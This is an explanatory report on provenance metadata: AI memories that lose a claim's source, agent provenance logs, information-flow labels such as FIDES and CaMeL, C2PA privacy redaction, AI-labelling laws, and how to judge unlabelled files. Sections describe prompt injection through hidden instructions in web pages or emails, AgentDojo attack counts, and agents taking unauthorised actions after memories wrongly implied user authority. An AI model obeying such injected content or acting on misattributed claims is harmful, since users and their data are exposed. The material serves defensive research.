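In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how often AI memories lose track of where a claim came from. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations in which the user stated a claim directly in one conversation, while in the other the same claim came from elsewhere, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never accepted it. Seven language models then each saved memories under seven different sets of instructions, for 49 combinations.

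In 48 of the 49 combinations, the models saved some unaccepted claims as memories that wrongly implied the user's authority. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it saved none of those claims. On average, the models saved 26.0% of the unaccepted claims, and they saved 17.8% of all unaccepted claims with too much authority. About two thirds of the saved claims therefore lost the limits their source had placed on them.

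Much of this loss came from the instructions given to the models. When Zhan and colleagues required the models to save a claim, 55.8% of unaccepted claims gained false authority. When they also told the models to preserve who had made the claim, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it, the figure fell to 9.9%, with almost no change in the number of claims saved.

The missing labels affected what agents did later. In a test of the whole process, agents took an unauthorised action in 16.9% of cases. That rate fell to 0.0% after the researchers added a step that predicted each memory's source and stored a label with it. The agents completed about 40% of legitimate tasks with or without this step.

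*How Much Should an Agent Remember* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), a report from IBM, describes a loss of metadata in software built for real use. The software's agents write short lessons after each task, and a second step merges similar lessons into guidelines. An early version of the merging step rebuilt each guideline's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped all other fields, including the number of lessons behind the guideline and a tag that a different team relied on.

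Image editors often lose manifests in the same way. IBM's developers added an automatic test that checks whether the lesson counts still add up after merging, but the count measures only how often agents reached a conclusion. One guideline with a high count contained bad advice about reading long lists, and agents that followed it missed every page after the first.

Other designs record which evidence each memory came from. The instructions for *H-Mem* (2026), a memory system, require every merged memory to list the IDs of at least two source events. A language model writes the list, so a real ID could still point to the wrong event. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) goes further and proves that, in its own design, a program can recover exactly the recorded sources if every memory cites recorded facts and the archive still holds the sources of those facts. The proof doesn't cover whether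 the summary is accurate.

There is little evidence about label loss in deployed agents. Zhan and colleagues adapted five of their seven sets of instructions from real memory products, but ran them in a shared test system rather than in the products. Jayaram and colleagues don't report how many guidelines lost fields or whether customers noticed. Neither paper can show what share of the memories in a working agent have lost their source.

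### A second agent and a file

The purchasing assistant might pass the minimum order to a second agent that fills in order forms. Along with the number, it could send the web address or an ID that points to a log entry. Souza and colleagues' model can represent several agents in one graph, so the number can still be traced to its source if both agents write to the same log.

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Some MCP-based systems record prompts and responses, but Souza and colleagues found that these records usually stay separate from the rest of the workflow. Suppose a purchasing assistant takes a number from a website and sends it to a second agent run by another company. If that company receives only the message, it can tell that the number came from the purchasing assistant, but not that it came from a website.

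Finally, the second agent writes the order form to a file. The file could list its sources in its text, or an extended attribute could hold the web address until a copy or upload drops it. A provenance log can point to the file, but someone who receives the file by email has no link to the log.

When an AI agent writes code, Cursor's Agent Trace format can link the code to a conversation, but it has no dedicated field for the web pages the agent read. Its list of related resources could hold the pages' addresses, but the draft specification doesn't require this. Without those addresses, a reader has to open the conversation, if it still exists, and look for the pages there. Agent Trace also excludes training data, so it can't show which datasets influenced the code.

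### What a provenance log can answer

To use Souza and colleagues' system, a programmer adds a marker to each tool's code and sends calls to the language model through a wrapper. The system records the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's word choices vary. It uses PROV's links to connect these records to the ordinary computing steps before and after each call.

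The test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics simulation scores several ways to print the next one, and an agent chooses between them. Each choice feeds into later ones, so one mistake could affect thousands of layers. An engineer can use the log to trace a strange choice back to the prompt and sensor data behind it, then list the later choices it influenced.

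In a preliminary evaluation, Souza and colleagues ran example queries on a workflow that imitated the printer's, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. They didn't measure how many steps the log missed or how much logging slowed the work. The main drawback is that programmers have to connect every tool. If a tool lacks the marker, the log omits its steps without any sign that they're missing.

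IBM's software can collect agent records by monitoring the code that calls the language model, importing records from a tracing service, or having the agent submit its own record at the end of a task. The last method works only if the agent submits the record. Jayaram and colleagues also list failures that produced no error, including one in which a piece of code for saving data never ran.

### Labels that restrict what an agent can do

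A log helps people investigate after something goes wrong, while information-flow labels can stop an action before it happens. Their main purpose is to defend against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email for an agent to follow. To do this, the software must track which data came from a source that an attacker could have changed.

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One states whether the data is trusted, and the other states who may read it. When the software combines data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. Written with ⊔, the symbol for combining labels:

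trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

{Ana, Ben} ⊔ {Ben, Carla} = {Ben}

In the second line, Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another. Only Ben may read a summary of both.

The table applies these rules to the purchasing assistant. Each row adds one item to the model's context.

| Item added | Its own label | Label of the whole context afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's request to reorder cups | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
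| Stock database: 120 cups left | Trusted, staff only | Trusted, staff only |
| Supplier's web page: minimum order of 500 | Untrusted, anyone may read | Untrusted, staff only |
| Company address book: delivery address | Trusted, staff only | Untrusted, staff only |

A note based on the database and the web page is untrusted and for staff only, which is stricter than the label on either source. If the company requires a trusted context for purchases, the assistant can't place the order. It also can't email the supplier, even just to repeat the supplier's own minimum order, because the software can't rule out that the stock figure influenced the message. The delivery address came from a trusted source, but if the model repeats it after reading the web page, the repeated address is untrusted.

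FIDES reduces this problem by keeping the web page out of the context. It stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can use a second model, which has no access to tools, to extract the minimum order into another variable. It can then put that variable into an order form without reading it. The company could require the supplier's name to be trusted but allow the quantity to come from an untrusted page.

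Sometimes the planning model has to see an answer before it can choose the next step. FIDES can then limit the second model's answer to yes or no. Such an answer is too short to contain hidden instructions, so the company's rules can allow the assistant to act on it. But the answer can still be wrong, since instructions on the page might fool the second model. The label restricts what the page can make the assistant do, but doesn't guarantee that the page's facts are correct.

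CaMeL, an earlier system, also separates planning from reading. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any untrusted content, and a second model extracts values from web pages and emails. Every value has a record of where it came from and who may read it, and CaMeL checks these records before each tool runs. These records are closer to real provenance than a label that only marks data as "untrusted". In an example from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the label likewise includes the name of the website a program fetched data from.

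CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some Python features make it hard to prove in advance where information can go.

### Safer agents that complete fewer tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with 36 attacks. The table shows the number of successful attacks after the researchers removed cases AgentDojo had misjudged. The last column is the average across the four kinds of task without attacks.

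| Agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4o | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 152 | 84% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 61% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |

Label checks stopped every attack but halved the number of tasks the ordinary agent completed. FIDES recovered part of the loss. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with label checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are now old, so agents built on current ones may lose fewer tasks.

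The way the researchers labeled the data makes the result of zero attacks less impressive. They marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A company has no list of the attacks it will face and could label a dangerous source as trusted by mistake. The tested version of FIDES also didn't include the yes-or-no answers.

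Some of the failed tasks couldn't have succeeded under the rules. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the labels are meant to prevent.

### How labels spread

In the cup example, a single web page made everything after it untrusted, which researchers call "label creep". It gets worse with long tasks and persistent memory, because labels accumulate and the rules provide no way to remove them. A label on nearly everything is also of little use for tracing, since it no longer shows which facts came from the web page.

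In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in groups of agents. An agent that received sensitive data kept the sensitive label from then on and passed it to any agent it sent data to. The researchers counted how many tool calls ended up with the label.

With five agents and 4 sensitive calls out of 20, sending every message through a central agent marked about 5 percentage points more calls than the ideal layout, because the central agent picked up labels from all the others. Letting every agent contact every other directly matched the ideal, but that layout has 10 connections to monitor with five agents and 190 with 20. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the spread of labels.

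No layout prevented the labels from spreading, partly because the simulation had no way to remove a label and assumed that every input influenced every output. The simulation also didn't use a language model, so its percentages don't show how far labels would spread in a real company's agents.

Another approach is to work out which inputs influenced an answer and drop the labels of the rest. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies the messages that influenced the answer and has the model answer again using only those. *Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs flowed into each tool call. In a test with an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels. In 3.9% of task runs, it missed a real flow of information, so the result could lose a label it needed.

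A person can also approve an action that the labels would block. If labels cover nearly everything, the agent will constantly ask for approval, and Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of confirming these requests.

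## Deciding what to remove for privacy and what the law says to keep

An AI agent's log usually stays with the company that runs the agent, but a label inside a photo goes to everyone who receives the file, along with any private information in the label. Software that strips labels sometimes protects people, so a rule to keep every label would do harm.

### What a label can give away

A phone can write the coordinates where each photo was taken into the photo's Exif fields. A picture of a sofa for sale may then reveal where the seller lives, and a picture taken in a women's refuge may reveal where the refuge is. The coordinates aren't visible in the image, so a platform that deletes them from every upload protects people who don't know they are there.

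Download marks can leak private information too. On his blog, text/plain, the Microsoft developer Eric Lawrence explains that the Mark-of-the-Web originally held a zone number but no web address because some addresses are private. Users could easily pass one on by accident if Windows stored it in a stream they never saw.

Windows also had a second kind of mark, a comment in the text of a saved web page, which did include the page's address. If the page came from a server that required a login, the address could contain the user's username and password. Attackers found such comments through Google and collected the passwords.

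Those passwords leaked because the comment was part of the file, so anyone who put the saved page online published the comment as well. A Zone.Identifier stream would normally have stayed behind on the user's disk. Developers need to choose a label's contents more carefully when the label is more likely to survive transfers.

Microsoft later added web addresses to the stream anyway, in Windows 10, and Lawrence comments that the company apparently decided the trade-off was worth it. WinRAR, however, drops the addresses when it extracts files, and macOS drops them when a user shares a file.

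Content Credentials can hold precise locations, times, editing steps and details about the creator, according to *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review by the World Privacy Forum, a US research group. The review also quotes C2PA's own study of possible harms, in which C2PA accepts that using C2PA tools "may result in human rights violations" and that governments might abuse the system.

For journalists and their sources, the danger often comes from combining details. Suppose someone films police at a protest and sends the clip to a reporter. The manifest may not name the person who filmed it, but it could give the place, the minute and the camera model. An official who also has phone location records might be able to identify them from that. Thumbnails are another risk, because an old manifest can contain a small copy of the picture from before an editor cropped out a face.

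However, the World Privacy Forum notes that missing C2PA metadata can count against a file when software or readers judge how far to trust it. The people with the best reasons to remove a file's history may therefore have the most trouble being believed.

### Removing the person but keeping the history

C2PA lets people remove private details mainly through redaction. Because the signed claim holds only a hash of each assertion, a newsroom can delete the assertion that gives the location and leave its hash in place, and the camera's signature still validates. The newsroom's program then signs a new manifest that lists the deleted assertion, so a program checking the file can tell that the deletion was disclosed.

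Someone could still recover a short value, such as the name of a town, from a leftover hash by hashing every likely answer and comparing the results with it. C2PA therefore lets the signer mix random data into an assertion before hashing it.

The World Privacy Forum points out that some types of assertion can't be redacted, and according to C2PA's study of harms, redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases. For example, any copy made before the redaction still has the location. The signature also stays, so it could link pictures to one camera if each camera has its own certificate.

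Leaving private data out from the start is safer. C2PA wants creators to choose whether to include their location or identity, but the World Privacy Forum warns that the companies building products may not follow this guidance.

C2PA has moved identity out of its core specification, so names are now mostly handled separately. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) defines an optional identity assertion that lets a person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and state their role in making the work. Some people want creators' names attached to every file to protect their rights, while others don't want to be identified. An optional field can suit both, unless a photo agency or platform starts refusing pictures without a name.

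A label can also identify a picture as AI-made without naming the person who asked for it. Such a label provides the disclosure that most of the new laws are concerned with and reveals much less.

### The AI label that Photoshop users can't turn off

People also object to labels for reasons other than privacy. In November 2026, The New York Times emailed its freelance photographers telling them not to use Photoshop 2027 (version 28.0.0 and later) on assignments for the paper. The email came from the director of photography, Meaghan Looram, and a deputy, Josh Haner, according to *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* (Brinsa, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed the email to the technology news site The Verge.

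Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026) quotes the email and The Verge's report. In the email, the New York Times warned that photographers may not realise when the new features use AI, and that a photo's metadata could describe it as AI-generated.

Adobe confirms that its programs add such metadata. When someone uses a "qualifying" generative AI tool, the program attaches C2PA metadata to the file, and the user can't disable this. The metadata may include:

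- the program and the AI model
- whether AI generated the whole picture or modified an existing one
- the date and time
- a unique identifier for the content.

Adobe says it adds the metadata because of new laws, naming the California AI Transparency Act and the EU AI Act. It adds no visible label, and using features based on what it calls traditional AI doesn't cause the metadata to be added.

Photoshop's optional Content Credentials, which record a picture's editing history, have a separate setting, which has confused people. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) describes a complaint that photos edited with Lightroom's Generative Remove tool kept the AI label even with Content Credentials turned off. A moderator on Adobe's forum replied that this was intentional and suggested using the Heal tool, which isn't generative, for small repairs.

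It is also hard to find out which tools qualify. The Verge reported that even some older features, such as automated selection, may now count as AI, and Adobe hadn't answered The Verge's questions when the report appeared. A user in the Adobe forum thread *Photoshop forcing Content Credentials on all exports regardless of AI usage* quotes an explanation that a few tools, including Remove, trigger the label only when an option to use Adobe's Firefly AI is on, and asks how anyone is supposed to know this.

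The Times has good reason to worry. It says it doesn't "retouch or digitally manipulate" its photos, and an AI label on one would suggest otherwise. But banning a version of Photoshop is an imprecise remedy. Adobe began adding the metadata across its programs in August 2026, so generative tools in Photoshop 2026 may add it too. A photographer who avoids generative tools in Photoshop 2027 should, by Adobe's account, get no label. The ban's advantage is that a photographer can check a version number more easily than the inner workings of every tool.

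Adobe's list of label fields doesn't include the tool used or the area changed, so removing a speck of dust and removing a person from a crowd could produce the same label. Adobe also lets each platform decide how to display the information, and a platform may show the same short AI notice for both edits. A full editing history would let readers tell the edits apart, but it would also publish more of the data that newsrooms remove to protect their staff.

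### Who must add a label, and who must keep it

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the duty now covers both. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July.

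Article 50(2) exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the material. Removing dust from a photo seems to be exempt, but removing a person doesn't seem to be. A program can't easily tell these edits apart, so the cautious choice for a company like Adobe is to label every use of a generative tool, although this produces labels that photographers consider misleading.

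The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which sets out how providers can comply, calls for two marks where the file format allows: digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text is exempt from both. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) observes that it is the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata.

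The European Commission stresses that signing the code is voluntary, and a provider can show compliance in other ways. The code also has a second part for businesses and organisations that use AI systems. Under Article 50(4), they must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The duty for text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

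Article 50(2) doesn't forbid removing marks, and the code only partly fills this gap. AI companies that sign the code must, where technically feasible, keep existing metadata marks on content their systems transform, and they must prohibit users from deliberately stripping the marks. But Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* reports that the code only encourages online platforms to preserve marks in uploaded files. A social media company that re-encodes an AI image and drops its manifest therefore appears to break neither Article 50(2) nor the code.

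Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, leave another gap. WITNESS (2026) urged the code's drafters to keep a measure on building marking into the models themselves. It argued that without this measure, individuals who run such models informally and people spreading disinformation would have no duty to mark anything. WITNESS wanted developers to add marking during training and anyone who adapts a model to preserve it where feasible. The final code only encourages model developers to help companies that build on their models to comply.

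California's AI Transparency Act, passed as SB 942 in 2024, covers providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden label in the images, video and audio their systems create, but the Act doesn't cover text. The label must include the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier, which is close to Adobe's list of fields.

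A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the Act's start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms from 1 January 2027. Large social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines will have to detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, tell users about it and let them inspect it. They also must not knowingly remove certain provenance data or its digital signature, to the extent technically feasible. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must offer a labelling option on new products.

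California bans platforms from stripping what it calls system provenance data, such as the type of device or AI system used. Platforms may still remove personal provenance data, which is data that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. Of the laws compared here, California's distinguishes most clearly between what to keep and what to delete. Its list of platforms doesn't include a newspaper's own website, so publishers can still strip both kinds of data.

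China's rules go further. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* summarises the labelling measures that the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issued with three other agencies. Covered providers must add a label to the metadata of all generated content, and platforms must check for that label and show users a notice. No person or organisation may maliciously remove, alter, forge or conceal a label. The word "maliciously" seems to leave room for someone who deletes metadata to hide a home address, but relying on that reading would be risky.

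India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. Services that let people create or alter content with AI must label realistic synthetic content prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social media platforms must also ask users to declare such content and use technical means to check the declarations. South Korea's AI Framework Act requires a label on the output of generative AI, but neither the Act nor the ministry's guidance specifies whether the label belongs in the file's metadata, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction*.

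| Law | Who must add a label | In what form | Who must not remove it | From |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI systems | Machine-readable; the code asks for signed metadata and a watermark | Nobody under the Act; AI companies that sign the code must keep existing marks | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| California, SB 942 | Providers with over a million monthly users | Hidden label in images, video and audio | Companies that license a system must keep its ability to label | 2 August 2026 |
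| California, AB 853 | Makers of recording devices, as an option for users | Hidden label in captured content | Large platforms and search engines | 1 January 2027 for platforms, 1 January 2028 for devices |
| China, labelling measures | Covered AI service providers | Label in the file's metadata | Anyone acting maliciously | 1 September 2025 |
| India, amended IT rules | Services for creating or altering content with AI | Prominent label, plus permanent metadata where feasible | Those services may not let users remove it | 20 February 2026 |
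| South Korea, AI Framework Act | Businesses offering generative AI | A label, with no stated place in the file | The labelling duty doesn't cover removal | 22 January 2026 |

California's platform rule is the most likely to change what happens to files. In the September 2026 audit, platforms had removed most of the original labels. TikTok already adds Content Credentials to re-encoded files, so a platform would have a weak argument that resizing a picture makes the loss unavoidable.

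### One upload with fields to delete and fields to keep

Suppose someone photographs a living room, uses an AI tool to add a dog and uploads the result to a large platform in January 2027. The platform has to decide which of the file's labels to remove and which to keep.

| Data in the file | What to do | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinates | Delete | They give the user's home address |
| Camera's serial number | Delete | It can link the photo to others by the same person |
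| Thumbnail from before the edit | Delete | It may show something the user removed |
| Statement that AI modified the photo | Keep | California protects it, and viewers' notices depend on it |
| Name of the AI system | Keep | It describes the system and not the user |
| Unique content identifier | Probably keep | California requires it, though the AI company may be able to match it to an account |
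| Photographer's name | Ask the user | Some want credit and others want anonymity |

The platform needs software that handles each metadata field separately. Deleting all the metadata would remove the AI statement along with the address, and copying all of it would publish the address.

For unsigned metadata, the simplest method is a list of permitted fields. The software reads the old file and copies only the fields on the list, which would include the IPTC field for AI use and exclude the coordinates. This protects privacy better than a list of forbidden fields, because a camera maker may invent a new field that nobody has thought to forbid. But the platform will also drop new provenance fields until someone adds them to the list.

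Removing private details from a signed manifest takes more work. The platform has to sign a new manifest anyway after resizing the photo, so it can redact the private assertions from the old one and list it as an ingredient. The AI company's signature then still protects the statement that AI modified the photo.

Redaction removes whole assertions, so it can remove the location and keep the AI statement only if the two are in separate assertions. The EU's code encourages this separation by asking AI companies to leave privacy-sensitive data out of the AI label or, if they need the data, to put it in a separate "metadata placeholder". IPTC interprets that as support for CAWG's metadata assertions, which are stored alongside the AI statement in the same manifest.

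TikTok's method of writing a new label is easier and carries over nothing private from the original. But it discards the original signature and the name of the AI system, both of which California law seems to protect. If regulators consider redaction technically feasible, a new label alone may not comply. Many tools still handle redaction badly, so platforms could argue for now that it isn't feasible.

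A platform could also store the full manifest on its own servers and show viewers only the harmless fields, but downloaded copies would then have no label.

Watermarks can undo a redaction. If the watermark in the living room photo points to a public repository, a checking program can use it to retrieve the original manifest, including the coordinates. Whoever runs the repository therefore has to redact the stored copy too or restrict access to its private assertions. The platform may have no control over that repository, so the user's editing program should remove the coordinates before storing the manifest there.

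## Judging a file that has no label

Redaction is only one reason a file may arrive without a label. The recipient has to decide whether the missing label is a reason to doubt the file, usually without knowing which tools handled it.

### Four possible histories

| History | Example | What could reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never labelled | A photo from a camera that doesn't sign its pictures | The name of the camera or program, if the sender knows it |
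| Lost by accident | A signed photo that a website resized | An earlier copy with the label still attached |
| Removed on purpose | A photo whose owner deleted the location, or an AI image that someone wants to pass off as real | An earlier copy, though it won't show the motive |
| Present but unread | An AI image with a watermark that only its maker's detector can read | A check with that detector |

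The first group, files that never had a label, will stay large. WITNESS's *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025) points out that a huge amount of media predates the labelling technology, and that millions of people use open-source AI tools that can bypass labelling rules. Some developers of such tools may want to comply but be unable to. According to WITNESS, C2PA doesn't work with tools that give users access to the system, presumably because a user could misuse the signing key.

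An unlabeled file rarely shows whether its label was removed or it never had one. C2PA states that its standard does not protect against someone removing a manifest completely, and Jia and colleagues conclude that missing credentials leave a picture's origin unresolved.

How common each history is depends on where the file came from. More than 99% of the news photos in IPTC's November 2026 sample had no manifest, so a missing manifest is normal on a news site. It would be much more unusual in a photo that came straight from a camera set to sign every picture.

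### One image, six transfers

Suppose someone on a Windows computer downloads a picture from an AI image generator. The generator has added a signed manifest and an invisible watermark, and stored a copy of the manifest in an online repository. The browser adds a Mark-of-the-Web.

The user copies the picture to a FAT-formatted USB stick and packs it into a ZIP file. A colleague unpacks the ZIP, commits the picture to Git, shrinks it with a program that doesn't support C2PA and uploads the result to a social media platform. The table combines what each tool normally does and isn't a test of the whole sequence.

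| After this step | Beside the file: Mark-of-the-Web | Inside the file: manifest | In the content: watermark | Separate record: manifest in the repository |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Download | Present | Present | Present | Can be found |
| Copy to the USB stick | Lost | Present | Present | Can be found |
| ZIP archive | Lost | Present | Present | Can be found |
| Git commit | Lost | Present | Present | Can be found |
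| Resize | Lost | Lost | Probably present | Can be found only through the watermark |
| Upload | Lost | Lost | Probably present | Can be found only through the watermark |

The Mark-of-the-Web is lost first, when the file is copied to the USB stick. A stick formatted as NTFS would have kept it for one more step, but it would then have been lost in Git. The manifest is lost later, during the resize.

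A label has to survive every transfer because each tool works from the copy the previous tool wrote. The Git user can't recover a label that the USB stick failed to store, however carefully they handle the file. A later program can add a new label or use the watermark to find the old manifest, but both require extra software and a readable signal.

The chances of survival at each step multiply, so one bad step can outweigh all the good ones. Suppose the download, the USB copy, the archive and the commit each keep the manifest 99% of the time, but the resizing program keeps it only 5% of the time. The chance that the manifest reaches the platform is 0.99⁴ × 0.05, or about 4.8%. Making the other four steps perfect would raise this only to 5%, while a resizing program that keeps the manifest 95% of the time would raise it to about 91%.

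In this example, a platform that checks only for manifests would show no notice on the picture, even if its software worked correctly. The colleague who resized the picture wasn't trying to hide anything.

### What a missing AI notice is worth

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a post without an AI notice is still AI-made:

P(AI | no notice) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

- p is the share of all posts that are AI-made.
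- d is the share of AI-made posts that get a notice.
- f is the share of genuine posts that wrongly get one.

Assume that p is 20% and f is 1%. Both figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a whole platform. For d, take the result of Indicator's first audit, in which platforms put a notice on 169 of 516 AI posts, or about 33%. Out of 10,000 posts, the numbers would be:

| | With a notice | Without a notice | Total |
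| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-made | 655 | 1,345 | 2,000 |
| Genuine | 80 | 7,920 | 8,000 |
| Total | 735 | 9,265 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,265 posts without a notice, 1,345 (14.5%) are AI-made. Before looking for a notice, a reader should have put the chance that a post was AI-made at 20%, so finding none is only mildly reassuring.

The answer changes with other measured rates. AI Forensics, a research group that investigates online platforms, found labels on about half of the AI imagery in its TikTok search results and 23% of that in its Instagram results. The Instagram figure comes from only 13 posts. The next table uses the same assumed values of p and f.

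| Share of AI posts with a notice | Where the rate comes from | Chance that a post without a notice is AI-made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | Hypothetical | 20.2% |
| 23% | AI Forensics, Instagram | 16.3% |
| 33% | Indicator's first audit | 14.5% |
| 50% | AI Forensics, TikTok | 11.2% |
| 61% | September 2026 audit, four platforms | 9.0% |
| 67% | Indicator's March 2026 audit, LinkedIn and Pinterest | 7.7% |
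| 95% | Hypothetical | 1.2% |

The share of posts that are AI-made matters as much as how often the platform labels them. If half the posts about a breaking news event are AI-made, a post without a notice has a 40% chance of being AI-made at Indicator's first rate, and a 25% chance at the 67% rate.

The audits used freshly made files, so these averages are also too optimistic for deliberate fakes. Someone who wants to deceive will try to remove the labels or choose a tool that doesn't add any, so the true rate for such posts may be close to the top row of the table. At that rate, a reader can learn almost nothing from a missing notice.

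The calculation applies only to posts on the platform, since downloaded copies usually leave the notice behind.

### When a missing signature could count against a photo

A picture is slightly more likely to be genuine if it has no AI notice, but less likely if it has no camera signature, because cameras sign genuine photos. Readers can easily confuse the two cases, since either the notice or the signature can come from a C2PA manifest.

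Some people want the public to treat unsigned media with suspicion once signing is common. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores compared unsigned media to a bank's website loading without the encryption that browsers now expect, in which case "You would instantly be suspect". flyingpenguin's blog post *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain’t Gonna Stop Deepfakes*, which quotes his remark from Fortune, says this abuses the analogy.

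The analogy has a serious weakness. A browser sets up its encrypted connection when the user visits the bank, so a missing connection points to a problem at that moment. But a photo may have passed through a dozen programs before anyone checks it, and any of them could have dropped the signature.

There is still a good argument for being suspicious of a file with no label. Susser and colleagues explain that deceivers will always benefit from stripping metadata unless checkers treat missing metadata as a reason for doubt. Treating it that way works only if genuine content has provenance metadata. It also requires websites in general to preserve and read the metadata, and Susser and colleagues doubt that this requirement suits a decentralised internet where some people are trying to cheat.

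Katz (2026), in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label*, is more hopeful, calling the new labelling laws the best chance of telling what is real. Katz works for Encypher, a provenance company. One of Katz's examples is a fabricated recording in which a candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote, which spread two days before Slovakia's 2023 election. Its makers had no reason to label it as fake, so provenance data would have helped mainly if listeners had expected genuine recordings to be signed. In 2023 they had no reason to expect that.

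Bayes' rule also shows how common signatures would have to be. This calculation again assumes that 20% of pictures are AI-made and that no AI picture has a valid camera signature.

| Genuine photos whose signature reaches the reader | Chance that an unsigned picture is AI-made | Genuine but unsigned photos per 10,000 pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 20.2% | 7,920 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 4,000 |
| 95% | 83.3% | 400 |
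| 99% | 96.2% | 80 |

At 1%, which is probably too high for today's news sites, a missing signature is practically no evidence. The first column counts only the signatures that reach the reader. If every camera signed its photos but websites stripped half the signatures, an unsigned picture would still be twice as likely to be genuine as AI-made.

Even at 95%, one in six unsigned pictures would be genuine, and the photographers who took them wouldn't be a random sample. WITNESS worries that people could trust one journalist's picture and reject another's because the second couldn't get, or safely use, the right tools. Courts might dismiss evidence of human rights violations because it has no cryptographic metadata. If platforms demanded identifying information, people who criticise the powerful might have to choose between being seen and being safe. WITNESS says nobody should automatically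 discredit content for lacking provenance data, which is one sign of authenticity alongside fact-checking and forensic analysis.

Suspicion of unlabeled files also gives dishonest people an excuse to dismiss genuine ones. Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, an account of a June 2026 workshop, notes that calling a genuine report machine-made takes almost no effort. Researchers call the benefit to the accuser the "liar's dividend". A politician caught on video could point to the missing signature, and the person who filmed it might have no way to show that the video is real. People already dismiss true images as synthetic, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

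Treating every unlabeled file as suspect would therefore be unfair now and would remain risky even if signing became widespread. A narrower rule makes more sense. If a photo agency signs everything and sends its files directly to a newsroom, an editor who receives an unsigned one should ask why, but should draw no conclusion from an unsigned copy found on social media.

### Showing only high-confidence results

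Young and colleagues at Microsoft propose that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results. Such a result requires a valid manifest that matches the file exactly, whether the manifest is still attached or was found through a watermark. A tool that also showed weaker signals would have to distinguish them clearly from high-confidence results.

This would spare readers many wrong answers, but it would leave most files with no answer until manifests become more common. Young and colleagues accept that companies have to choose between showing a little very reliable information and a lot of less reliable information.

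Young and colleagues also consider high-confidence results impossible for files signed on an ordinary offline device, such as a camera, because its owner may be able to tamper with the signing process. They want manufacturers to build in secure enclaves, protected areas of hardware that guard the signing key. Until then, photos from many honest witnesses would not qualify for high-confidence results.

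Readers still draw conclusions when a file has no label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a survey that asked 1,354 people whether news posts with images were true. The posts included true and false claims, and both AI-made and human-made images. An earlier study had used only misleading AI images, so it couldn't detect side effects on other posts.

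AI labels made participants less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images. But the labels also made them more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. Participants seem to have treated the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true, although it describes only the image's origin. A real photo of an old flood correctly has no AI label, but it is still misleading if the caption says the flood happened today.

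Höltervennhoff and colleagues connect this with earlier research on fact-checking labels, which found an "implied truth effect". When some posts have warnings, people trust the posts without warnings more, because they assume someone has checked them.

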